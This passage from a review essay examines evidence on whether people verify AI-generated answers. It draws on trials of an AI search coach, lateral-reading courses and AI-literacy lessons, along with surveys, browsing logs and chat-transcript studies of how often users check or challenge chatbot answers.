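In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tried to build that link with an AI coach designed to teach people how to check while they searched. They published their analysis plan in advance. Each of 261 people answered one medical question: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps lower back pain. The correct answers came from Cochrane Reviews, which assess the medical evidence and support only melatonin.

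The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three search pages. The first had only a list of links. The second added an AI overview above the links, and the researchers had set up this overview to give the wrong answer when someone searched for the medical question. The third had the same misleading overview, plus a chatbot beside the results that introduced itself as a Digital Literacy Copilot.

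The copilot's instructions drew on lateral reading and SIFT. The copilot asked people how they would word a search or judge a source, and the researchers had told it not to answer the medical question itself. It had no access to people's searches, clicks or results, so it could respond only to what they typed to it.

| | Plain search | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
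| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, among those who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Results opened per person* | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| Searches per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

*Calculated from the two rows above it

The wrong overview clearly lowered the share of correct answers, by almost 23 percentage points. It is uncertain whether the coach undid any of this harm. People with the coach were right nine points more often than people with only the overview, but a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. They were right 14 points less often than people with plain search. Bink and colleagues describe the coached group as matching plain search because that difference (*p* = .043) missed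 the strict threshold they had set for four tests, but it is fairer to call the result inconclusive.

The coach had a much clearer effect on searching. The groups with the overview differed only in whether they also had the coach, and 64.2% of people without the coach opened at least one result, compared with 42.4% of people with it. The planned analysis found no significant difference in the number of results people opened, but the averages in the paper leave out everyone who opened none. When those people are included, the average is 1.21 results per person without the coach and 0.69 with it.

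So a coach that recommended looking at several sources led people to look at fewer, probably mainly because of time. Almost everyone used the coach (89 of 92), and 92% turned to it before searching. They exchanged an average of about five messages with it over three minutes. The researchers had expected the whole study to take seven minutes, and everyone received £1. By the time people reached the search results, they had already used up much of the effort they were willing to give, and there was an answer at the top of the page.

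Many people also misunderstood what the coach was for. They treated talking to it as the search itself and expected it to give them the answer, and some thought it was searching on their behalf. One participant asked it, "Can you tell me?", which gave the paper its title. Another complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The coach also couldn't see the results page, so it could describe a good source but not point to one.

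People who opened at least one search result were right in 62.0% of cases, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. People chose whether to open results, so careful people may have been more likely both to open them and to answer correctly. The mix of groups would account for only about four of the 22 percentage points, because the plain-search group opened the most results and had no wrong overview to mislead it. If opening results caused the whole gap, the coach's effect on searching would have lowered its users' accuracy by about five points, which might have hidden some of its benefit.

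Search results were also biased, with snippets that answered only "yes" twice as common as those that answered only "no". People strongly preferred the "yes" snippets. Of the first results they opened after each search, 56.0% had a "yes" snippet and 1.8% a "no" snippet. This helped them judge melatonin, which works (89.4% were right), but not antioxidants (41.7%) or traction (32.6%), which don't. Someone who follows the coach's advice to compare sources, but opens only those that say a treatment works, won't see any disagreement.

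Some people found the coach friendly and easy to use, and one said it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others called it tedious and wanted a direct answer. The coached group's slightly lower confidence could be due to chance, though Bink and colleagues suspect that the coach's questions made people more aware of what they didn't know. People who exchanged more messages with the coach tended to answer correctly more often, but that could also be due to chance (*p* = .105).

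The experiment can't show whether the coach causes underreliance, because the overview was wrong by design. A coach that made people distrust every overview would have scored just as well as one that helped them recognise a bad overview. A single session also can't show whether people would search better the next time, which is the main reason to teach them instead of giving them the answer.

Bink and colleagues suggest building the guidance into the results page, for instance by highlighting signs of a reliable source. Users would then see the guidance while choosing a source and have more time left to read. This would also suit the tenant, who has perhaps three minutes for the deposit question and would do better to spend them reading the housing office's guide than discussing how to recognise a good source.

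## Trials of training in checking

The coaching chatbot tried to teach people to search while they were looking for an answer, which used up time they needed for reading the results. A course teaches the skill in advance. The most successful trials so far taught students lateral reading and tested them on websites. Trials of lessons about AI have mostly been shorter, and none of those described here gave people practice in checking an AI answer against an outside source.

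### College courses in lateral reading

In *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four lessons of about an hour each to a nutrition course at an American state university. Students watched videos about evaluating websites, evaluated some themselves, and then watched a recording of a researcher checking the same sites. No one taught the lessons live, so other courses could add similar ones cheaply.

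Eighty-seven students took a test before and after the lessons. In one task, they had to decide whether a website that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source on global warming. A search would have shown that the website had funding from fossil fuel companies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the whole test (of 13) | 3.95 | 7.08 |
| Students who left the climate website to consult another source (of 87) | 3 | 67 |
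| Students who left it and raised a sound objection to it | 2 | 36 |
| Students who took a .org address as a sign of reliability | 23 | 7 |
| Students who took links or citations as a sign of reliability | 21 | 7 |

The lessons were better at getting students to leave the page than at helping them interpret what they found. Of the 67 who left, 31 still trusted the website or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. The result in the last row of the table is encouraging for checking AI answers, which often come with links too.

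The trial had no comparison group that went without the lessons, so some of the gain may come from taking a similar test twice. It didn't come from an easier second test, because two class groups took the two versions in opposite orders, and on each version the students tested after the lessons scored about three points higher than those tested before them. The lessons were about nutrition and the test covered social and political topics, so students could apply the method to a new subject. But the instructions for the climate task reminded students that they could open a new tab and search. Only three students acted on that reminder before the lessons, but people reading an AI answer at home don't get one.

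In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), four instructors at an American public university taught the same civics course to nine class groups. In five of the groups, 136 students also had six class sessions on fact-checking and three online assignments, using a curriculum close to SIFT. The 94 students in the other four groups took only the usual course, as a comparison group. Everyone took a test in week 3 and another in week 10, about two weeks after the last fact-checking session. On the second test, the students taught fact-checking were more likely to read laterally and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy.

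Students who attempted more of the online assignments were more likely to benefit. This may mean that practice helps, or only that keener students do more homework. Students' prior knowledge of the media was not linked to benefit. The course took more staff time than Breakstone's because the instructors trained before the semester and met regularly during it.

These two results fit the wider pattern in *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), which combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to judge sources. The average benefit was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects, and training worked better when it used the open internet.

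But results varied widely between studies. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.33 and 1.17. If effects follow a normal curve, roughly one programme in seven would have no effect or do harm, so a school can't assume that a course works just because it teaches a promising method.

### A trial with the general public

College students have to attend their courses, and many earn marks for doing so. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) instead describes a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about a particular claim. The researchers compared both with a control group.

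Both kinds of teaching seemed to make people search more. They also improved discernment slightly, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer differed detectably from the control group.

Forgetting may not explain this, because discernment had by then improved in all the groups, including the control group. The untrained people may have caught up because judging news items was itself good practice, or because the later items were easier. An advantage too small to detect could also have survived. The trial provides no evidence of a lasting benefit, but in an earlier experiment, reported in *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media*, Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023) found that a brief lesson in media literacy still helped people tell true from false two weeks later.

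The German trial found no evidence that either kind of teaching backfired, although Aslett and colleagues found that searching can make people believe false articles. On average, people who learned lateral reading trusted untrustworthy sources less, and people who learned to search for claims trusted trustworthy sources more. Both changes differ from the general suspicion that some warnings produce.

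### Judging a source and checking a claim

Many courses teach people to judge sources and to check claims as if they were one skill. In *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration*, McGrew and Reynolds (2026) studied what students said about their research during lessons that presented both as lateral reading. They concluded that the two tasks involve different reasoning and that teachers should teach them separately.

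In the deposit example, the tenant can judge the housing office's website by asking who runs it and whether they are in a position to know the law. But to check the 60-day limit, the tenant has to find a sentence about the same deadline, make sure it covers the same kind of tenancy, and notice any conditions attached to it. A tenant could judge the website correctly and still misread the page.

Users of AI assistants mostly need to check individual claims. In Breakstone's climate task, students judged whether a whole website was trustworthy, so their success doesn't show that they could find one wrong number in an otherwise sound answer. The German lesson in searching for claims is closer to what users need, so its small and possibly short-lived effect is a better guide to what similar training might achieve with AI answers than the large gains in the college courses.

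### Explaining how AI works and fails

Many proposals for AI literacy start from the idea that people who understand how a chatbot works will be more careful with its answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT predicts words, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

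The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, the students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they rejected it, they chose from four other answers.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time | 4.3 min | 0.9 min |
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |
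| Discernment | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The longer text didn't significantly reduce overreliance, and it significantly increased underreliance. If the same rates held for an assistant that was wrong only 5% of the time, students who had read it would make the right choice about the assistant's answers 63% of the time, compared with 79% for the other students.

The trial is too small to show whether the text reduces overreliance, though. Overreliance was seven percentage points lower among students given the full text, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27 points lower to about 13 points higher. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger trial would probably not find a large effect, but their data can't rule one out. They also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, which removed careless readers from only one group and should have made the text look more effective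 than it was.

Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Taking longer didn't clearly help either, because students who spent more time accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru describe two studies of them. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. This warning identified when the AI was likely to fail, so people had a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

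A video can also leave people doubtful without helping them judge what is true. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2023 trial that randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the third saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and judged whether the event had happened. Half were AI-generated fakes.

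The video about fake news made people more likely to call an item false, whether it was genuine or fake. The odds rose by 16%, enough to turn a 52% chance into about 56%. Sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well people told genuine items from fake ones, was 0.14 with that video and 0.12 with no video, so both groups were close to guessing. Many viewers wrote that the video had scared them, and some didn't know "what to believe anymore".

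Even the rise in suspicion is less certain than it looks, because the analysis that found it treated about 7,000 judgements as independent, although each person had made eight of them. When the researchers calculated one response-bias score per person, the three groups didn't differ significantly (*p* = .117). The lack of improvement in discernment is unsurprising, since the video contained no advice on how to check a story.

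### Practice in questioning a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils at a French middle school attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they also predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

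| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was that, after starting with a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked follow-up questions roughly twice as often. They also accepted fewer incomplete prompts. This may be partly because they were more willing to rewrite any prompt, as the workshop's effect was not significantly larger for incomplete prompts than for complete ones (*p* = .228). Their final answers were slightly better.

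The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and losing them could have changed the results in either direction.

The workshop deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources. The first answer was often poor because it lacked information that the pupil could supply, so a follow-up question, which is a same-model check, worked reasonably well. The tenant has no missing information to supply. If the assistant has learned the wrong deadline, a better prompt may only produce a more detailed explanation of the 60-day limit.

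The trial also gives a reason not to judge training by surveys. Pupils' own ratings of how well they understood and used AI were unrelated to their scores (*r* = .01). In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who read the full text also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they didn't use its answers more wisely.

### Whether practice works better than facts

The trials taught quite different things, and most of them measured success soon afterwards.

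| Trial | Teaching | Last test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakstone and colleagues | Four hours on judging websites, with practice | After the last lesson | Far more lateral reading, better judgements |
| Brodsky and colleagues | Six class sessions and three assignments, with practice | About two weeks after the last session | More lateral reading, better judgements |
| *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* | Lateral reading or searching for claims | Two weeks later | Small early gains, no distinguishable lead at the end |
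| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute text about ChatGPT | Straight away | More right answers rejected |
| Tulin and colleagues | Two-minute video about AI fakes | Straight away | No better discernment |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop on AI, with practice | Two days later | More follow-up questions, slightly better answers |

Lessons with practice had better results than lessons without it, but the comparison isn't fair. The lessons with practice lasted hours, while the others lasted minutes. The tests also suited some lessons better than others. Students who had practised judging websites took a test on websites, while students who had read about ChatGPT had to solve maths puzzles.

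Even so, teaching users only facts about how chatbots work will probably do little. Knowing that a chatbot predicts words gives the tenant as much reason to doubt a correct 30-day limit as the false 60-day one. This knowledge can help the tenant decide whether to check, but the tenant still needs a way to find the real rule.

None of these trials ran a fair test, which would give one group lessons on how AI works and another group equally long lessons in opening cited sources and searching for claims. Both groups would then judge a mix of right and wrong AI answers with access to the web.

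### Whether AI help weakens people's own judgement

People might also learn to spot falsehoods by watching an AI do it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this at MIT with 67 adults from the United States and Britain, who completed three sessions over four weeks.

In each session, participants first judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Participants rated those items again, then judged new ones without help. The researchers had tested the chatbot beforehand and removed the items it got wrong, so it was unusually reliable in these sessions.

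The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average while people were using it. The results without help were worse in the last session than in the first:

| Unaided accuracy | Change from first to last session | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| At the end of the session, after using the chatbot | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7* |

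*Calculated from the paper's test statistic

The larger figure, which made headlines, compares the end of the last session with the end of the first, when people had already used the chatbot once. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (MIT News, 2026) wrongly described it as a decline "compared to before the study started".

If people had lost a skill, the loss should still have been there when they returned two weeks later, so the test at the start of each session is the better measure. Its result is compatible with no change or with a 15-point loss. Rani and colleagues point out that people seemed to recover between sessions, and suggest that short-term dependency or tiredness explains the steeper fall at the end. But the 8.5-point difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

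The design can't separate skill loss from other causes of the decline, mainly because everyone used the chatbot. A group judging the same items without it might have declined as much by its third 40-minute session, through boredom or fatigue. The researchers also seem to have divided their 49 items among the sessions, so the last set may have been harder.

Accuracy fell only for fake items, which is evidence against simple tiredness, because people who had stopped paying attention would probably make more mistakes on real items too. However, the same pattern would appear if the fakes in the last session were more convincing.

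In the Althea experiment, too, people who had used the AI were no better at judging new claims ten days later than people who had read unrelated news. Together, the two experiments give fairly good evidence that AI help doesn't teach people to detect falsehoods, and only weak evidence that it makes them worse at it. Both measured unaided judgement, so neither shows whether people who rely on AI become less likely to open a source.

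About a quarter of the MIT participants felt they were getting better at detecting fakes. People may have learned more from some conversations than others. Those whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate at the start of sessions (*r* = 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the outset tended to be less accurate (*r* = −0.31). Danry recommends chatbots that ask questions rather than give answers. But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some strong correlations could be due to chance. The chatbot also adapted to each person, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

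### What it would take to form a habit

People can have a skill and never think to use it. In psychology, a habit is something a person does almost automatically in a familiar situation, such as fastening a seat belt when getting into a car. Habits form when people repeat the same action after the same cue. They form more readily if the action takes little effort and is soon rewarded.

Checking AI answers fits most of these conditions poorly, including the need for a clear cue. "Check when something looks wrong" fails with a convincing fabrication, and "check every answer" has a clear cue but takes too much effort. Brodsky's students learned to "check their emotions", meaning to make a habit of fact-checking anything that provoked a strong reaction. That suits an outrageous social media post, but a 60-day deadline provokes no reaction. A better cue would be something the user is about to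 do, such as sending a letter or making a payment, because the user will notice it whether or not the answer is right.

Habits also need repetition. A tenant may ask about a deposit only once every few years, so a checking habit tied to deposits would never form. The habit would have to cover more occasions, such as any deadline the tenant plans to rely on. The courses gave students several weeks of practice, but the teacher or the assignment prompted each check. After the course ends, students have to notice for themselves when to check.

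The effort of checking depends partly on the assistant, because reading a passage shown beside a claim is quicker than searching independently. The design of the screen may therefore matter as much as the training in whether users keep up the habit.

Students who check are often rewarded with a discovery because their lessons contain many deceptive websites, but such rewards are scarce outside the classroom. If one everyday answer in 17 has a major error and a check catches 60% of errors, a user who checks everything will find an error about once in 28 checks. For local voting rules, where about one answer in seven was wrong or out of date, it would be about once in 12. Checking only the more error-prone kinds of answer therefore saves time and makes each check more likely to find an error. Confirming a right answer could also be rewarding if the user cares enough about the decision to value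 the reassurance.

No trial described here reports whether people checked AI answers unprompted, in daily use, weeks after the training. Brodsky and colleagues tested students about two weeks after the last session, but through a course assignment, and they didn't measure the habit of checking emotions because it is hard to capture in a test. The German trial recorded searching and followed up after two weeks, but the result reported for the follow-up is how well people told true from false. The MIT experiment followed people for four weeks but didn't measure checking.

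Researchers could run such a trial with existing tools. With participants' consent, they could randomly assign people to training and, a month later, use a browser extension like the one in *The Decision to Verify* to count how often participants open a source without being asked after reading an AI answer.

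## What users check in everyday use

None of the training trials followed people into daily life, but surveys, browsing logs and chat transcripts give some idea of what users do when nobody has taught or asked them to check. The figures seem inconsistent. In one survey, 38% of users said they always verify what an AI tells them. In American browsing logs, people clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits. In transcripts, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to.

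### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (December 2025) reports on an online survey, conducted a year earlier, of 192 people's experiences with ChatGPT. Most respondents were in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used such tools, 38% said they always verify the information, 51% do so selectively, and 11% never do.

The participants were probably more careful than most people. The researchers recruited them through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% already knew that AI systems fabricate. The questionnaire also included an example of a fabrication, which lowered some participants' trust and may have affected their answers. A few contradicted themselves, saying both that they verified everything and that they relied on AI summaries without question.

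Other surveys that the paper cites found less checking. In one by the consultancy EY, only 27% of people in Germany said they verify AI content. In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who checks only some answers still relies on others unchecked.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* asked 63 final-year computer engineering students an open question, "Describe how you identify LLM hallucinations?" The answers contained 96 usable comments, about 44 of which described some form of checking. Of those, 70% involved a source other than the assistant, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code, and 30% involved asking the same model again. These are shares of comments, not of students, and the students weren't asked how often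 they check. They also had course materials to compare answers with, which the tenant asking about deposits doesn't have.

Three larger surveys asked about clicking on links:

- Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week said how often they clicked through to its links.
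- The 2026 edition of the Reuters Institute's annual news survey asked people who use chatbots for news how often they click through to the original news source. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives further results from the 27 countries and territories where it asked this.
- Ipsos ran a nationally representative study in Britain for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports how many people said they would click on at least one media link in a response, but gives neither the sample size nor the exact question.

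| Survey | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Had seen an AI search answer that week | Always or often click | 33% |
| | | Sometimes click | 37% |
| | | Rarely or never click | 28% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Use chatbots for news | Always or often click | 42% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Use ChatGPT | Would click at least one media link | 26% |
| | Use Google's AI summaries | Would click at least one media link | 34% |
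| | Use Google's AI Mode | Would click at least one media link | 37% |

Only 9% of respondents in the 27 places used chatbots for news, so the 42% of them who regularly click through made up just 4% of everyone surveyed. Chatbot news users were also unusual in that they tended to follow the news keenly. Among them, the share who regularly click through ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Ipsos figures cover what people said they would do, which is easier to overstate than what they did last week. The AOP has an interest in the results because its members earn money from visits to their sites.

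Users who click a link are not always trying to check the story. Among chatbot news users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail. They were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the story or learn about its source, but by at most nine percentage points.

### What browsing logs record

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed people's recorded browsing rather than their recollections. In March 2025, 900 American adults from a panel designed to represent the population let software record every web page they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary.

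The software recorded addresses and times but not clicks, so the researchers had to infer the clicks. They repeated the searches in April and saved the results, along with up to three of the sources each summary cited. If the next page someone visited was one of those sources, the researchers counted the visit as a click on the summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier report on the same data, adds that a page listed in both the summary and the ordinary results counted towards the summary.

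| Next action after a search page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site* | 65% | 69% |

*Calculated from the other rows

The summaries may not have caused all of these differences, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions. People who want a quick fact may ask a question, read the answer and leave whether or not an AI wrote it. Chapekis and colleagues used a statistical model to control for the wording of the search and each person's habits. When there was a summary, people were still less likely to open an ordinary result and more likely to stop. The gap in opening results was smaller for longer searches, which are probably closer to the questions people ask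 a chatbot.

Newer figures are less direct evidence of checking. The Reuters Institute cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. This is consistent with users clicking fewer links, but presumably most of the lost visits would not have been attempts to check an AI answer.

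*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which people pointed at ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates for any system tested. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. The click rate is low for people who had little else to do, but it is still far above 1%, perhaps because people behave more carefully in a study or because a chatbot's references are more prominent.

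### Why an unclicked link may still hide a check

Suppose the tenant searches for the deposit rule and Google's summary gives 60 days. The tenant may then type in the housing office's web address and read in its guide that the limit is 30. Pew would count this successful check as leaving for another site. If the tenant closed the browser and phoned the office instead, Pew would count that as ending the session.

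The method also misses some clicks on the summary itself. It covers only the first three sources and only the next page visited, so it leaves out anyone who opened a fourth source or came back to the summary later. Google may also have changed a summary's sources between the original search in March and the repeat in April, in which case a real click would be misclassified.

Laboratory records in *The Decision to Verify* show that most participants opened at least one outside page, but they reached only about 1% of those pages through the chatbot's own links. Someone who counted only clicks on those links would have concluded that almost nobody checked.

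People can also check the name of a source without opening it. *AI Versus Accuracy* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes interviews with 20 users, in which participants scanned the citations for familiar names such as CNN and took these as a reason to trust the answer. One called trust "a transitive property". Glancing at names can expose an answer that rests on an anonymous forum post, but it can't show whether CNN reported what the assistant claims. Similarly, the tenant who sees the housing office's name beside the 60-day limit still doesn't know whether the limit is correct.

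These points make 1% a poor estimate of how often people check, but they don't show that the true figure is high. If people who saw a summary had been checking it by other routes, they should have searched again or visited other sites more often than people who saw none. They did so slightly less often, 65% of the time compared with 69%. The largest change was that more of them stopped browsing. Some may have called someone to check, but it is more likely that most had the answer they wanted.

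### What people say back to the assistant

Chat transcripts sometimes show whether someone doubted an answer, which browsing logs can't. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two large public collections of transcripts. ShareChat contains conversations people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute, and the researchers used those in English from the United States up to July 2025.

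They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. In 368,644 pairs, the assistant had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user's reply engaged with it. The researchers sorted these replies into three groups:

- **Accepting** means carrying on without any visible doubt.
- **Checking** means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
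- **Challenging** means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a different one. A reply that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as a challenge.

Checks and challenges together made up 28.7% of the replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). The ShareChat figure may be higher partly because people choose what to share, and an argument with a chatbot is more interesting to read than a smooth exchange.

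### How far to trust the 28.7%

There were too many messages to read by hand, so an AI model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted them using fixed written rules. Its input was the answer, the reply and a little of the earlier conversation. One person judged a sample without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with its labels for 89% of the checks, 92% of the challenges and 81% of the acceptances.

Errors among the acceptances matter most because acceptances were the largest group. On these figures, about 26% of all replies were correctly labelled as checks or challenges, and about 14% were wrongly labelled as acceptances. The true share of checks and challenges would therefore be between about 26% and 40%, depending on how many of the mislabelled replies belonged in those two groups. A second person might also have labelled the replies differently, which the researchers did not test.

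The percentage also leaves out users who read an answer and didn't reply, as when the tenant reads "60 days" and closes the chat. This could make the figure too high or too low, because satisfied users often leave without replying, but so do users who go to look the answer up elsewhere.

The 28.7% figure measures how often people voice doubt, not how often they find errors. Transcripts don't record outside checks, so a user who searched the web and found the answer correct would appear to accept it, while one who found it wrong might come back with a correction and appear to challenge it. Transcripts also don't show whether a challenge was right. Someone who wrongly tells the assistant that the limit is 45 days counts as a challenger, just like someone who has read the guide and says 30. And asking "Are you sure?" is a same-model check, which sometimes leads an assistant to abandon a right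 answer.

### Talk of evidence without the evidence

Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for signs of supporting evidence. Of the answers that people engaged with, 31.9% contained phrases that invoked an authority, such as research, experts or reports, and 1.33% contained a web address. Answers with such phrases were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

Both numbers need adjusting because the phrases were found by a word search, and when a person examined about 20 of the flagged answers, only 67% really invoked an authority. That would lower the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with an address. Because the sample was so small, the researchers consider anything from 10 to 20 times plausible.

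The 1.33% figure probably understates what users saw, because the collections did not preserve everything on the screen. Perplexity is a search engine built around citing sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the data contained a written web address. The saved ChatGPT and Gemini conversations had no separate field for sources. The transcripts do contain a gap between talk and evidence, but nobody can tell from them how wide it was for users at the time.

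The data show little sign that users ask for evidence when an answer lacks it. Relative to accepting an answer, users were about 1.7 times as likely to ask for support, and 1.9 times as likely to dispute the answer, when it contained a link as when it did not. Links may have given people something to object to, or assistants may have supplied links mainly on contentious subjects. Requests for support and disputes were also each about 1.2 times as likely when the answer told users to verify the information.

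The wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user would do next. A statistical model given only features of the wording could tell one kind of user reply from the others 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model given only the subject, the type of request and the stage of the conversation did slightly better, at 59%, so the user's aim seems to have mattered more than the assistant's wording.

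### A minority of conversations hold much of the doubt

Users questioned answers more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users expressed doubt in more than 70% of those replies. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task.

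Technical help probably ranks first because users notice mistakes there without looking for them. When code fails to run, the user reports it, and this counts as a challenge even though the computer did the checking. A wrong deposit deadline, by contrast, produces no error message. The lower figure for writing also makes sense, since a draft letter contains fewer claims that could be false.

After a challenge, the user's next reply was another challenge 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after an acceptance. Most of this difference arises because some conversations are more argumentative throughout. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, which keeps the amount of doubt the same but breaks any link between one reply and the next, about three-quarters of the difference remained. Discovering an error could also put people on their guard, but the order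 of replies explains only the smaller part of the difference.

The collections don't show why those conversations differ. Some people may be sceptical on every subject, or anyone may become sceptical when an assistant keeps failing at a task. In the laboratory, some people checked every answer and others checked none, which suggests that checking is a personal habit, but the transcripts don't track individuals across conversations.

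### Fitting the records together

The figures conflict largely because they count different things. Someone might read 100 AI answers in a month and check the five that matter, opening a cited source for one and searching separately for the other four. In a survey, they would truthfully say that they check selectively. A browsing log would show them clicking on a source for 1% of answers. A transcript might show no checking at all, unless one of the searches turned up an error and they returned to the chat to complain.

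That example covers the 51% who said they check selectively, but not the 38% who said "always". People who verified everything would have clicked far more often than Pew found, even if they made some checks by other routes. The Reuters Institute's survey also fits Pew's tracking data less well than the institute suggests when it calls them broadly in line. If the 33% who said they always or often click had clicked on one summary in ten, and everyone else on none, the overall rate would have been above 3%. The surveys mostly covered different countries and months from Pew's data, and some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary search results. Even so, the most likely explanation is that people overstate how often they check, perhaps because they mainly remember the times they did.

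Judging from this evidence, people probably check a small minority of the AI answers they read, mostly without using the links provided, and express doubt more often than they look for evidence. Nobody has yet recorded the same people's survey answers, browsing and chats. Doing so would show how much of the gap between reported and observed checking is exaggeration.

### What decides when people check

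The main reasons users give for checking an answer are that a mistake would have a greater impact, that they cannot judge the answer from their own knowledge, and that it seems illogical. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said all three made them more likely to verify an answer.

Almost every source links checking to the stakes. Participants in that survey verified material for essays and work but not simple facts or matters of no personal importance. In open comments to the Reuters Institute, people said they look for a second source on subjects such as health and politics. CJR describes users who used a chatbot for orientation but turned to established news outlets for important stories. This behavior makes sense if checking takes effort, but almost all the evidence for it is self-reported. The answers in Pew's logs and in the transcripts aren't sorted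 by how much was at stake.

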